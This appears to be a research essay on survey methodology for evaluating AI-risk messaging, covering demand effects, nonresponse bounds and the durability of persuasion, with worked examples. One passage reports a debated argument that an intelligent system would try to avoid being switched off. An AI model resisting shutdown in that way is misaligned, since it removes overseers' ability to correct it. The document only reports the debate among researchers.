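The response rate was 95%, so missing answers could have changed the result only slightly. If all four of the missing researchers had said yes, the share reporting a lasting effect would be 53%, and if all four had said no, it would be 49%. The figure therefore describes the people Gates contacted, but the high response rate doesn't show that their answers are accurate. All 82 respondents had to guess what they would have believed in July without a conversation in February or March, and they could have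 been wrong in the same direction. Some may also have said yes out of politeness. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022), Gates suggests that coming across as friendly probably helped the interviews go well.

The question also doesn't specify the direction of the effect. A researcher who first heard of the alignment problem in the interview and decided it was a confused idea could truthfully report a lasting effect. Of the 47 respondents who had called the alignment argument valid at some point in the interview, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the rest. Chance could explain that difference, but these figures give no reason to read "a lasting effect" as "more worried about AI".

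Gates had also asked some of the researchers during the interview whether they had changed their minds. Of the 58 with an answer on record, 24 said yes, although Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed theirs. Those who said yes were much more likely to report a lasting effect months later, and Gates suggests using the question as a litmus test. The correlation shows that people describe themselves fairly consistently, but not that their descriptions are true, since someone who likes to see themselves as open-minded could say yes both times.

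A counterfactual version of the follow-up would have asked for two numbers:

1. How likely do you think it is, from 0 to 100%, that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe?
2. Suppose our interview had never taken place. How would you answer question 1 today?

The word "today" matters because, if Gates had asked what the researchers thought before the interview, the difference would include everything they had learned about AI in the following five months. A researcher who answers 15 and then 10 is reporting that the interview alone raised their estimate by 5 points, and one who answers 10 and then 15 is reporting that it reassured them. Both would have counted as a yes in Gates's survey. Researchers could still guess wrong, so the result measures what they believe the interview did to their views.

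Better still, Gates could have randomly assigned half of the researchers who agreed to an interview to the spring and the other half to the autumn, then asked everyone for a risk estimate in July. This design would not depend on anyone's memory, but with about 48 people in each half, the margin of error would be around 10 points, so it could detect only a large effect.

### What people can usefully report

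Self-reports are more useful for finding out why an argument fails. The researchers Gates interviewed were split on the claim that a highly intelligent system would try to avoid being switched off because that would stop it from reaching its goals. The most common reasons for rejecting the claim were that designers would not give a system such goals, or that human oversight would catch the problem. A speaker can prepare answers to both objections. People don't always know why they believe what they do, so a stated objection may not be the real obstacle. But collecting objections doesn't require anyone to guess what they would have believed without the interview.

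Actions are useful evidence because other people can check them. Gates's question about new actions combined two claims, that the researcher had done something new and that the interview had caused it. To check the first, researchers could be asked in a follow-up what they did, and a reader could then look for the paper, grant application or new project. The second is harder to check because it depends on what the researcher would have done without the interview, which is as hard to know as what they would have believed without it.

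People may also not act on an interest they express. During the interviews, 13 researchers expressed interest in working on AI alignment. Eleven of them answered the later question about new actions, and none reported any. With so few people, this could easily be chance. If each had the same 15% probability of acting as everyone else, the chance that none of the 11 would act would be about one in six. Still, anyone who had counted those 13 as recruits in March would have had no reported actions to support that count in July.

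## Answers given to please the researcher

People who give a risk estimate right after reading a warning about AI don't have to remember or imagine an earlier view, but they can often tell which answer the researcher hopes for, and some will give it.

A demand effect inflates a study's result only if respondents do three things. First, they have to work out what the study is for, which is easy if a survey asks about human extinction, shows an article on how AI could cause it and then asks again. Second, they have to want to help. Orne, who described the problem in 1962, thought participants try to be "good subjects", but some don't care what the researcher wants and others do the opposite. Third, they have to move their answers toward the result the researcher wants.

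Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because if only one group reads the article, only that group learns how to oblige. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, express the problem as an equation, which for a persuasive message becomes:

observed difference = persuasion effect + (demand shift in message group − demand shift in control group)

Suppose an article really raises risk estimates by 4 points, and a quarter of its readers add another 8 points to please the researcher, which raises the group's average by 2 more. If the control group reads nothing and has no reason to adjust its answers, the experiment will show an effect of 6 points. The extra 2 points would cancel out only if the control group felt the same pressure to please the researcher.

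### An argument about music

A survey by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, shows how hard it is to distinguish between persuasion, answers given to please the researcher, and noise. The group's September 2024 report, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, describes four polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main one. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of eleven arguments, said whether they understood it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again.

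Ten of the eleven arguments were real, and the other was a control containing only the claim that AI might contribute substantially to making music. The same introduction described each one as an argument that advanced AI "might threaten humanity".

In the main poll, 20% of participants raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% kept them the same. The average rise for the ten real arguments was about 1.3 percentage points. If about 100 people moved up and 75 moved down, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in either direction about 7% of the time.

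The control argument ranked third from last at raising estimates, ahead of two of the real arguments. It ranked third from the top for being compelling, perhaps because it is a good argument about music. Its readers saw the same introduction as everyone else, which hinted at the survey's purpose. We would expect the music argument to do about as well as the others if that hint alone caused the rises, but also if people's answers varied at random. With roughly 45 readers per argument, and the 15-point standard deviation for individual changes assumed earlier, each argument's average has a margin of error of about 4 points. That is three times the average rise, so we can't use the poll to tell these explanations apart or to rank the arguments reliably.

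The survey gives some evidence against a very strong demand effect. It made its topic obvious and repeated the question within minutes, yet four fifths of participants did not give a higher answer. Some of them may have wanted to look consistent, though, which would hide both persuasion and a wish to please.

In earlier rounds, when AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least 21 of the 28 changes would be falls about once in 160 times. The counterarguments may have convinced people, but they may also have suggested that AI Impacts doubted the argument and would welcome a lower number. AI Impacts compared different rounds of polling, so other differences between the rounds could also have contributed. Randomly choosing who saw the counterarguments within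 one poll would have ruled out those differences.

The answer format also affected the results. People who used a slider changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice. People who chose from buttons gave lower estimates before reading anything. Nathan Young, who helped run the survey, suggested that buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. If so, people took the options as a sign of what answers were normal.

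One of the real arguments, the argument from expert opinion, may have contained a similar hint. It gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction, and it did worst at raising participants' estimates. Their initial estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. As one reader of the post pointed out, many participants may have moved towards the experts' lower figure, which would not mean that they had misunderstood the argument or were trying to please anyone.

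AI Impacts called the project a "small and scrappy poll" and did not check it carefully for errors. Some answers make little sense as considered judgements. For example, one participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for compellingness but cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

### Telling participants the hypothesis

Researchers can study demand effects more directly by telling some participants the expected result and seeing whether this changes the experiment's outcome. Mummolo and Peterson (2018) did this in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeating five well-known political science experiments in five online surveys with more than 12,000 people. In one experiment, participants read about a white supremacist group's request to hold a rally, with or without an emphasis on free speech, and said whether they would allow the rally.

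Before each experiment, the researchers randomly assigned participants to learn nothing about its purpose, get a hint or read the hypothesis. In another version, one group read that the researchers expected a positive effect and another that they expected a negative one. In the last three surveys, some participants could also earn an extra $0.25 by giving answers that supported the hypothesis.

Without the bonus, knowing the hypothesis did not make people more likely to confirm it. On Mechanical Turk, the bonus increased the effect by 14 percentage points in an experiment about going to war with a democracy and by about 5 points in one about welfare. It made no detectable difference in samples from the survey company Qualtrics. Mummolo and Peterson conclude that worries about demand effects in survey experiments may be largely exaggerated.

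One objection is that many participants weren't paying attention, which *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, raises as a possible explanation for the result. Mummolo and Peterson's own checks partly support this. Without any information, a third of participants picked the right hypothesis from a list. In the rally experiment, stating the hypothesis outright raised that share by only 14 percentage points.

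This makes the test much weaker than it looks. If everyone who learned the purpose from that statement changed their answers enough to add 10 points to the effect among them, the average effect across all participants would rise by only 1.4 points. The first survey divided its 1,395 participants among six combinations of information and article, so if answers had a standard deviation of 30 points on a 100-point scale, the margin of error for that change would be nearly 8 points. Pooling the surveys narrows the margin but doesn't increase the share of participants who learned the purpose.

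Mummolo and Peterson also looked for people who could work out a study's purpose on their own. Those who had guessed the first experiment's hypothesis showed an effect about 6 points larger in the second experiment than others did. The difference could easily be chance, but taken at face value it would mean that demand raised the average effect from about 18 points to 21.

A difference of three points hardly matters when the effect is 18 points, but it would matter a great deal for AI risk arguments, whose effects have often been between 1 and 10 points. Mummolo and Peterson make an exception for studies that try to detect very small effects, as studies of AI risk messages often do.

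### Pushing answers both ways

De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth tried to measure how large a demand effect could be. In seven online experiments with about 19,000 people, they used eleven standard economic tasks, such as deciding how much money to share with a stranger. Some participants read a weak hint that the researchers expected people to give, invest or work more than they normally would, while others read that the researchers expected less. In the strong version, participants read that they would "do us a favor" by choosing more, or less, than usual.

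If the hints are stronger than any cue already in the study, the answers people would give without any wish to please must lie between the two hinted averages. The same reasoning gives bounds on a message's effect. Here is an invented example with risk estimates:

| Group | Told to expect lower answers | No hint | Told to expect higher answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 29 | 30 | 31 |
| AI risk message | 33 | 34 | 36 |

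The usual comparison gives an effect of 4 points. The lowest possible effect is the message group's lowest average minus the control group's highest, 33 − 31, or 2 points. The highest possible effect is the message group's highest average minus the control group's lowest, 36 − 29, or 7 points. Leaving aside sampling error, a wish to please the researcher can't account for the whole effect, because even the lowest possible effect is above zero.

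In the real experiments, the averages under the two weak hints differed by 0.13 standard deviations and were often too close to distinguish. Under the strong hints, they differed by 0.6 standard deviations. If risk estimates had a standard deviation of 25 points, those differences would be about 3 and 15 points. De Quidt and colleagues consider the weak hints more informative than the cues in a typical study, and conclude that demand effects are probably modest.

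The approach works well for large effects. In one task, participants repeatedly pressed two keys, with or without pay for their score. The estimated effect of pay was between 0.67 and 0.75 standard deviations with weak hints, and it stayed clearly above zero even with strong hints. The approach is less informative for small effects. If both groups in an AI risk experiment responded to weak hints by the average amount, evenly in both directions, the true effect behind an observed 4 points could be anywhere from about 1 to 7 points.

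The method also assumes that people don't defy the researcher. De Quidt and colleagues checked this by having people do a task twice, the second time with a strong hint. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% did not change and 5% moved the other way. The 5% who defied the request are few enough for the bounds to hold, but the results also show that most people will comply when asked plainly.

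Two further results bear on surveys about AI. Participants responded to hints about as much when real money was at stake as when their choices were hypothetical. In a sample designed to resemble the American public, people who passed an attention check responded more strongly to hints than those who failed it. This difference supports the objection to Mummolo and Peterson's result. An audience that listens closely for an hour may be both easier to persuade and more likely to notice what the speaker wants.

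### How far the reassurance extends

Newer studies mostly find that demand effects rarely overturn a large result. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) tested whether a dishonest researcher could change a study's conclusion by using strong hints to push one group's responses up and the other's down. They tried this on four standard findings in economics, with students, Prolific members and Mechanical Turk workers. The hints did not eliminate or reverse any real effect, but where the expected effect was zero, they produced a false positive in the larger online samples. The false positive is the more worrying result for tests of an AI risk message that may have no effect.

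*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 estimates from 52 studies that told participants what to expect. On average, participants' answers moved 0.21 standard deviations towards the hypothesis. The results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a shift of 0.89 towards the hypothesis to one of 0.46 away from it. Researchers therefore can't correct for this effect by subtracting a standard amount, or even be sure of its direction.

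*How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) reviews the evidence and argues that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem. That is a reasonable conclusion about economics experiments, where researchers usually take some care to hide their hypotheses, but participants can see that a persuasive message about AI risk is meant to change their minds.

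There is less evidence about demand effects outside laboratories and online surveys. *The effects of demand characteristics on research participant behaviours in non-laboratory settings*, an earlier systematic review, found only seven suitable studies, one of them an experiment. Mummolo and Peterson note that demand effects in laboratories come mainly from the subtle cues of researchers who meet participants in person, which an online survey removes. Those cues are present again at a public event like the one at Harvard, so the online results are weak evidence about what people write on a form while the speaker is still in the room.

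Researchers can check whether participants are giving answers to please them, even when a study's purpose is obvious. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment, tested whether following certain creators changed people's politics, and 73% of respondents listed that as one of the study's likely aims. The researchers used public records to identify the 28% of participants who falsely said they had voted in the 2024 election. If a habit of giving agreeable answers explained the results, these participants should have shown larger effects, but their results were almost the same as everyone else's. The check is imperfect because someone may lie about voting to look like a good citizen without wanting to please a researcher.

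### Asking the same question twice

Asking people for a risk estimate both before and after a message makes an experiment more precise, but it also draws attention to what the study measures and may make people reluctant to change their first answer. Respondents who see the purpose and want to help will exaggerate a change, while those who want to seem consistent will hide it.

In six experiments, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston got similar results whether they asked the question only after the treatment or both before and after. They calculated that detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 1,000 people when the question is asked only afterwards, and 200 to 600 when it is asked both times. By January 2025, at least 88 studies had cited their paper to justify asking twice, according to Jordan and colleagues.

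The larger replication by Jordan and colleagues found that asking beforehand shrank effects by about a fifth, which suggests that people's tendency to stay consistent with their earlier answers is the bigger problem. In the experiments that gave different groups different messages, asking beforehand also cut the standard error by 31% to 48%. If a message raises risk estimates by 6 points and is tested on 300 people per group, a single question afterwards would give about 6 points with a margin of error of 4. Asking both before and after might give 4.8 points with a margin of about 2.4. The second result is too low on average, but it is better evidence that the message had an effect.

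Researchers often put the two questions far apart, hoping people will forget their first answer. Jordan and colleagues varied the distance at random and found that it made almost no difference within a single survey. The shrinkage was 54% among people who correctly described whether their answer had changed and 2% among the rest. This fits the idea that people who remember their first answer stick to it. But the message affected who described their change correctly, so Jordan and colleagues treat the comparison as only suggestive.

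Some authors read too much into this research. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a survey experiment about automated nuclear weapons, cites Clifford and colleagues and Mummolo and Peterson to argue that worries about participants trying to please the researcher are overstated, but neither study tested questions about nuclear war or extinction. Participants may also remember a percentage more easily than a position on an agreement scale, which would make them more inclined to stay consistent when they estimate risk.

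Large studies of AI persuasion now routinely measure opinions both before and after the conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), participants rated a political issue on the same three questions before talking to an AI system and immediately afterwards. An AI risk study could question all participants afterwards but only a randomly chosen half beforehand. If the message had a smaller effect in that half, the difference would estimate how much asking beforehand had reduced the effect.

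### Remedies

A placebo message helps only if it suggests the same purpose as the real one. The control group in the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi read no headlines, so its members had less reason to guess that anyone wanted them to sound worried. A survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), had a better control. All participants were told that they would read a passage about AI safety, then were randomly assigned one of three warnings or a *WIRED* article about preventing malicious use of AI. The *WIRED* article did not mention existential risk, so people who read a warning still had a clearer idea of what the researcher might want to hear.

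Researchers can also even out the pressure by giving both groups the same hint, for example that they expect high estimates. If the hint shifts everyone's answers in the same direction by the same amount, the shift cancels out when the groups are compared. De Quidt and colleagues tried this with the key-pressing task and got estimates within 10% of the ordinary one. The method would work less well if the message made people more eager to help.

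Researchers can also disguise a study's purpose. Mummolo and Peterson describe one study in which researchers hid their interest in racial attitudes by telling participants it was about "people and places in the news", and another in which they put the key information in a letter to a newspaper. A study of AI risk could ask about AI alongside pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids. This would make the purpose less obvious before participants read the message, but probably not after they have spent ten minutes reading about AI. Cover stories also deceive participants, which Mummolo and Peterson argue may often be unnecessary.

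A later survey that seems unrelated to the first can further reduce answers given to please the researcher. Participants might read the AI article on Monday and receive a general survey about the future from a different research team on Thursday, with one question on extinction, so they would have little reason to connect the two. But if the effect falls from 6 points on Monday to 3 on Thursday, the researcher can't tell whether the desire to please had inflated Monday's result or the persuasion had faded. To separate these explanations, the researcher could send the disguised survey to a random half of participants and an openly connected one to the other half, both on Thursday.

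Anonymity makes it easier to disagree, but a respondent can still guess which answer the researcher wants. Economists have tested the effect of anonymity with sharing games in which even the experimenter could not know who gave what. Some of these studies found that people then gave much less, and one found little difference. The economist George Loewenstein suggested that participants might infer from elaborate secrecy that the researcher expects them to be selfish. An organiser who promises anonymity also needs a way to match each person's answers over time, such as a code that only the respondent knows.

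Actions that require some sacrifice are harder to fake than answers. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants could give real money to charity after a conversation with either an AI system or a professional fundraiser. The share who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with the AI. But people can still give money to please the researcher. In the sharing game used by de Quidt and colleagues, people gave 17% less after a weak hint to give less than after a weak hint to give more, and 42% less with strong hints. Signing a petition requires less sacrifice than donating, so it offers weaker protection against this problem.

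Actions also measure something different from beliefs. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested AI persuasion on 14,779 people. It raised the share who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points, but they found no evidence that effects on attitudes went together with effects on behaviour. Someone may donate to an AI safety group because a persuasive person asked, without thinking extinction any more likely, or may raise their risk estimate a great deal and give nothing. To find out whether an argument changed beliefs, researchers still have to ask people what they believe. They can add weak hints toward higher and lower answers at the end to see how easily people's answers move.

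## People who drop out before the last question

When a study surveys people twice, fewer usually answer the second time, and those who drop out may be the ones the argument failed to persuade. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because people drop out after they are assigned and researchers can compare only those who remain.

### When missing answers matter

Suppose 100 people join a course on AI risk, all with risk estimates of 30. The course convinces 60 of them, who raise their estimates to 50. The other 40 stay at 30, so the average rises by 12 points. If the final survey lands in the spam folders of half the convinced and half the unconvinced, the 50 people who answer will still show a rise of 12 points. The estimate is less precise but not biased. But if 50 of the convinced answer and only 10 of the unconvinced, the survey will show a rise of almost 17 points, even though everyone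 answered truthfully.

Sometimes a trait the researcher recorded explains who left. For example, students may miss the last survey because of exams, which distorts the average if the course affected students differently from everyone else. The researcher can correct for this if the students who left reacted to the course the same way as those who stayed.

Dropout is harder to correct for when the message itself drives people away. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Missing Data*, a guide to analysing experiments, describes how a treatment can affect whether someone answers. Suppose two groups of 500 people each have an average risk estimate of 30, and one group reads an article about extinction. The article changes nobody's mind, but the 50 most sceptical readers, who average 3, get annoyed and close the page. The remaining 450 average 33, so the experiment shows a 3-point effect that doesn't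 exist.

People's beliefs can also keep them from starting a survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take a survey, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Dietterich read the questions and declined, objecting that many of them assumed an "existential-risk perspective". The survey, which 2,778 people answered, produced the 16.2% average risk estimate for AI researchers. If many others refused for Dietterich's reason, that average is too high, but his refusal alone doesn't show how many did.

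Two surveys can have similar totals even if many people left between them. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) describes a course in which 27 students answered the first survey and 29 answered the last. Three of the 29 had enrolled after the first survey, and some of the original students had withdrawn.

### The missing half of the Harvard audience

The Harvard talk had a similar problem. Of the 129 people who answered Kestin and Soares's survey before the event, 31% did not answer again afterward. The total number of answers fell by only 12%, to 113, because 24 of the people who answered after the talk had not answered before it.

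| Surveys answered | People |
|---|---|
| Both | 89 |
| Only the first | 40 |
| Only the second | 24 |
| Neither | about 27 |

The average rise of 6.4 points describes the 89 people who answered both surveys. About 91 others were in the room, and if their views changed by c points on average, the change for the whole audience was

(89 × 6.4 + 91 × c) / 180

The audience's average rose by 6.4 points if the missing people changed as much as the rest, and by about 3.2 if they did not change at all. The rise disappears only if the missing people's average fell by about 6.3 points.

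A fall that large seems unlikely. Among the 89, rises outnumbered falls by 23, so the missing people would have needed 23 more falls than rises to cancel that out. Around 3 points is more plausible, because people who found the talk unconvincing or already familiar had less reason to scan a code afterwards. But some of the 40 may have left to catch a train, and some of the 24 may have arrived late.

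Kestin and Soares acknowledge that nonresponse may have biased their results. A useful check would be to compare the first answers of the 40 people who did not answer again with those of the 89 who did. If the 40 had started at 35 instead of about 50, that would suggest sceptics were more likely to leave. Similar starting points would be reassuring, but they wouldn't show how the 40 reacted to the talk.

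The share of people whose estimates rose is also uncertain. It was 33% among the 89, but across the whole audience it could be anywhere from 16%, if none of the missing people's estimates rose, to 67%, if all of them did.

### Assuming the worst

Researchers can calculate bounds on an average in the same way, by filling in the missing answers with the lowest and then the highest possible values. For the Harvard audience, this gives a range too wide to be useful. If the people who answered only one survey gave the same average answer as the 89 did in that survey, the average change across the whole audience could be anything from a fall of 27 points to a rise of 35.

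People drop out of randomised studies too. Suppose a researcher assigns 500 people to read a message and 500 to a control group, then later asks them to estimate the risk on a scale from 0 to 100. In the message group, 400 people answer, with an average of 40. In the control group, 350 answer, with an average of 35. The simple comparison gives an effect of 5 points. To find the lower bound, the researcher assumes that the 100 people missing from the message group would have said 0 and the 150 missing from the control group would have said 100, which gives −22.5 points. Swapping these values gives the upper bound, +27.5 points.

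The distance between the bounds is

range of the scale × (share missing from message group + share missing from control group)

which here is 100 × (0.2 + 0.3), or 50 points. Recruiting more people doesn't help. As Coppock, Gerber and colleagues (2017), in *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes*, explain, a larger sample reduces the sampling error but leaves the bounds equally far apart. Only a higher response rate brings them closer together without further assumptions.

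These bounds are wide because they allow for every missing person having held the view that would shift the estimate most. But some people leave because of what they believe and others for unrelated reasons. Rubinstein, Agniel and colleagues (2024) developed bounds for such a mixture in *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness*. In a simplified version, the researcher assumes that a tenth of the missing people in each group could hold any view and that the rest resemble the respondents in their group. The effect in the example is then between about 2 and 7 points. The lower bound reaches zero when the share who could hold any view rises to about 18%. Readers can then judge whether that many people are likely to have left because of their beliefs.

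### Trimming the larger group

*Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2009) gives another way to narrow the range in randomised studies. The method assumes that treatment affects response in only one direction. In the example, where the message group responded more, this means the message may have led some people to answer but did not stop anyone from answering.

The calculation has four steps:

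1. Everyone who answered in the control group would also have answered after reading the message. They are always-responders, people who would answer whichever group they were in.
2. Chance formed the groups, so if 350 of the 500 people in the control group are always-responders, about 350 of the 500 in the message group are too.
3. The other 50 respondents in the message group answered only because they had read the message. Nobody can tell which 50 they are.
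4. The researcher removes the 50 highest answers from the message group to get the lowest possible effect on always-responders, then puts them back and removes the 50 lowest to get the highest possible effect.

The share to remove is the difference between the two response rates divided by the message group's response rate. Here that is (0.8 − 0.7) / 0.8, or 12.5% of the 400 respondents. If the 50 highest answers average 90 and the 50 lowest average 2, the bounds are

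lowest effect = (400 × 40 − 50 × 90) / 350 − 35 = −2.1

highest effect = (400 × 40 − 50 × 2) / 350 − 35 = 10.4

This range is a quarter as wide as the worst-case range, but it still includes zero, so the 5-point difference does not show that the message raised anyone's risk estimate, even before allowing for sampling error.

Lee developed the method to study Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. Researchers had assigned applicants at random, but could compare wages only among people who had jobs. Four years later, about 61% of the programme group and 57% of the control group had wages to compare. Worst-case bounds put the programme's effect on wages between −75% and +80%, while trimming narrowed this to between about −2% and +9%. At 90 weeks, wages were missing for about 54% of people, but the trimmed bounds ran only from 4.2% to 4.3% because the two groups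 had almost the same share of missing answers, which left very little to trim.

That precision depends on the one-direction assumption, which Lee calls "fundamentally untestable" with data only on assignment, response and outcomes. The assumption is doubtful for messages about extinction, which may make some people more likely to answer a second survey and others less likely. Suppose the message in the example brought in 110 respondents and drove away 60. The totals would still be 400 and 350, but only 290 people in each group would be always-responders, so removing 50 people from the message group would not make the groups comparable.

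Dropout can bias the comparison even when both groups have equal response rates. The message might drive away 50 sceptics while 50 worried people leave the control group because they had hoped to read about AI. Lee suggests comparing the starting characteristics of those who remain, which would reveal this particular imbalance.

Lee also describes a method by Zhang and Rubin that works without the assumption if the two response rates add up to more than 100%. In the example, they add up to 150%, so at least half of each group must be always-responders. The researcher would have to trim 150 people from the message group and 100 from the control group, which gives a much wider range. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (Okamoto, 2023) offers a compromise that replaces the strict assumption with a probabilistic one and adds an assumption about how outcomes are distributed.

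*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on how people work with AI, shows that the answer can vary widely within one study. For one task, trimming 24% of the control group's results put the effect between −7.0 and −3.3, so it was negative even in the most favourable case. For another, the simple comparison gave an effect of +0.8, but trimming 29% gave bounds of −1.6 and +1.9. According to the paper, the one-direction assumption is also less clear for the second task.

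Information collected before the message can narrow Lee's bounds. Suppose half of the 400 respondents in the message group say 10 and the other half say 70, and their answers before the message predict exactly who will say which. Removing the 50 highest answers from the whole group lowers its average from 40 to about 36. If response rates are the same for both kinds of people, the researcher can instead remove 25 from each half, which leaves the average at 40. Earlier answers never predict later ones this well, but collecting a risk estimate before the message should still help. *Generalizing Trimming Bounds for Endogenously Missing Outcome Data Using Random Forests* (2023) extends this approach to many starting characteristics at once.

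Even narrow bounds apply only to always-responders, the people who would answer a survey about AI whatever they had read. They may be unusually interested in the subject.

### Giving some answers more weight

Weighting produces a single estimate instead of a range. The researcher estimates how likely each kind of person was to respond, then weights each respondent by 1 divided by that probability.

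Suppose 100 students and 100 professionals take a course. At the end, 80 students answer, with an average rise of 4 points, and 40 professionals answer, with an average rise of 10. The average across the 120 respondents is 6 points, but it underweights professionals. Weighting each student respondent by 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 and each professional respondent by 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 raises the average to 7 points.

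The weighted figure of 7 points is correct only if the people who left would have given the same answers, on average, as those in the same group who stayed. Statisticians then call the missing answers ignorable. If none of the 20 missing students and 60 missing professionals had changed their minds, the true average would be 3.6 points, and the weighted figure would be further from it than the unweighted 6.

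Researchers can include many more traits, and they should include the starting risk estimate. But two professionals who both gave a starting estimate of 30 may react differently to the same course, and only the one who liked it may answer again. The data recorded before the course may not distinguish them.

### Finding a few of the missing people

Coppock and colleagues recommend spending more effort on a random sample of the people who did not answer. A researcher with 500 missing people may not be able to afford repeated calls or large payments for all of them, but can often afford them for 100. Because the 100 are chosen at random, their answers represent all 500 if everyone in the sample replies. If some do not, the researcher needs worst-case values only for the share of the 500 that those people represent.

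Coppock and colleagues tested this by repeating an experiment on news articles. Participants read an article saying either that American voters were sharply divided or that they were looking for common ground. Ten days later, they were asked in a second survey to rate how far apart typical Democrats and Republicans were, on a scale from 0 to 6. Of the 1,980, 536 did not complete it. Among those who did, the article about division raised the average rating by 0.13, with a margin of error of the same size. Worst-case bounds on the effect ran from −1.54 to +1.71.

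The researchers then randomly picked 50 dropouts from each group and offered them $4 instead of the original $1. Seventy-two of the 100 answered and were paid $288 in total. Their answers narrowed the bounds to between −0.34 and +0.57, which still included zero but ruled out the large effects in either direction that the first bounds allowed. The late respondents' averages were close to those of the people who answered the first time, so there was little sign that the dropouts held very different views.

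The method assumes that people give the same answer in the follow-up as they would have given in the original survey. A larger payment, or a phone call instead of an online form, could change their answers. The argument's effect may also have faded by the time researchers reach them. Researchers running an AI risk study should therefore contact the follow-up sample within days, using the same questions and format.

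Kestin and Soares could not have followed up with individual respondents, because their surveys were anonymous. An organiser who wants to follow up could have someone outside the research team keep a list linking each attendee's code to an email address.

### What to look for in a study

AI safety courses lose enough people for attrition to matter. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reports on an online AI safety course run by BlueDot Impact. In the June intake, 67% of participants attended the eighth session, compared with 71% in March, and 50% submitted a final project, up from 36%. Jones suggests that an extra week of material may have lowered attendance. BlueDot also broke up discussion groups that had become too small, so some people may have left because their new meeting time didn't suit them rather than because they found the arguments weak.

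Jones measures attendance and project quality, not changes in belief. Suppose the people at the eighth session had raised their risk estimates by an average of 10 points since the start. If the absent third had not changed their estimates, the average rise across everyone who started would be 6.7 points. A survey attached to the final project would miss half the participants.

Many programmes don't publish the figures readers need for this calculation. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit of 17 programmes that train people for careers in AI safety, found that only two published a response rate for the survey behind their results. One was MATS, a research fellowship, where 46% of alumni responded. At that rate, an answer given by 80% of respondents could be true of anywhere between 37% and 91% of all alumni. Evaluators can often use public records instead of a survey to check whether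 someone works in AI safety or has published research, as the audit points out, but they can't check beliefs this way.

A randomised study should report each group's response rate, because an overall rate of 75% would hide the gap between 80% and 70% that made the 5-point effect in the earlier example so uncertain. It should also compare, within each group, the starting beliefs of people who dropped out and people who stayed. If the dropouts in the message group started at 15 and those in the control group at 30, the message probably drove away sceptics.

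The main analysis should keep everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, even if they quit the course, because dropping those who quit would bring back self-selection. If a course raises the risk estimates of the two thirds who finish it by 9 points and does nothing for the rest, the average effect of being assigned to it is 6 points. To measure that effect, researchers need to keep surveying people after they leave the course.

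## How long a change lasts

Someone who raises their estimate of AI risk after a talk may have returned to their old estimate a month later. That matters if the organiser hopes people will vote differently or change careers, but hardly at all if the organiser is collecting signatures at the door.

Durability is the difference between the message group and the control group at a later survey, divided by the difference at the first:

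durability = (later message mean − later control mean) / (first message mean − first control mean)

Suppose the message group reads an article on extinction and averages 36 just afterward, while the control group averages 30. The effect is 6 points. Thirty days later the averages are 35.4 and 33, so the effect is 2.4 points and the durability is 40%.

Researchers have to survey the control group again, because other things also change people's answers during those 30 days. Here the control group rose by 3 points, perhaps because of the news. A team that surveyed only the readers again would compare their 35.4 with the control group's original 30 and wrongly conclude that 90% of the effect had lasted.

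Durability can be low even if readers keep their new view, because the ratio measures how much difference the article still makes. If the readers had stayed at 36 while the control group heard the same argument on television and rose to 33.6, the durability would also be 40%.

### What two measurements leave open

If the effect shrinks by the same proportion every day, its half-life, the time it takes to halve, is

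30 × ln 2 / ln (1 / 0.4) = 22.7 days

or about 23 days. But the effect could also have dropped to 2.4 points within a week and stayed there. Both patterns fit the two measurements, and they lead to very different forecasts.

| Days since the article | Steady decay | Quick drop, then stable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| 30 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 90 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

A third survey on day 10 or day 90 could tell them apart if it were large enough. With a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting the original 6-point effect takes about 270 people per group, but detecting a 2.4-point effect takes about 1,700. If two thirds of participants come back, the study has to start with about 2,550 per group. With 300 per group, an estimated later effect of 2.4 points would have a margin of error of 4 points, so the effect could have disappeared completely or not faded at all.

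### Advertisements that fade within a week

The best-known case of rapid decay comes from *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011), which studied about $2 million of television and radio advertising for Texas governor Rick Perry early in his 2006 re-election campaign. The researchers randomly chose when the advertisements started in each of 18 media markets and how often they appeared on television. Interviewers surveyed randomly selected voters every day without mentioning the advertisements.

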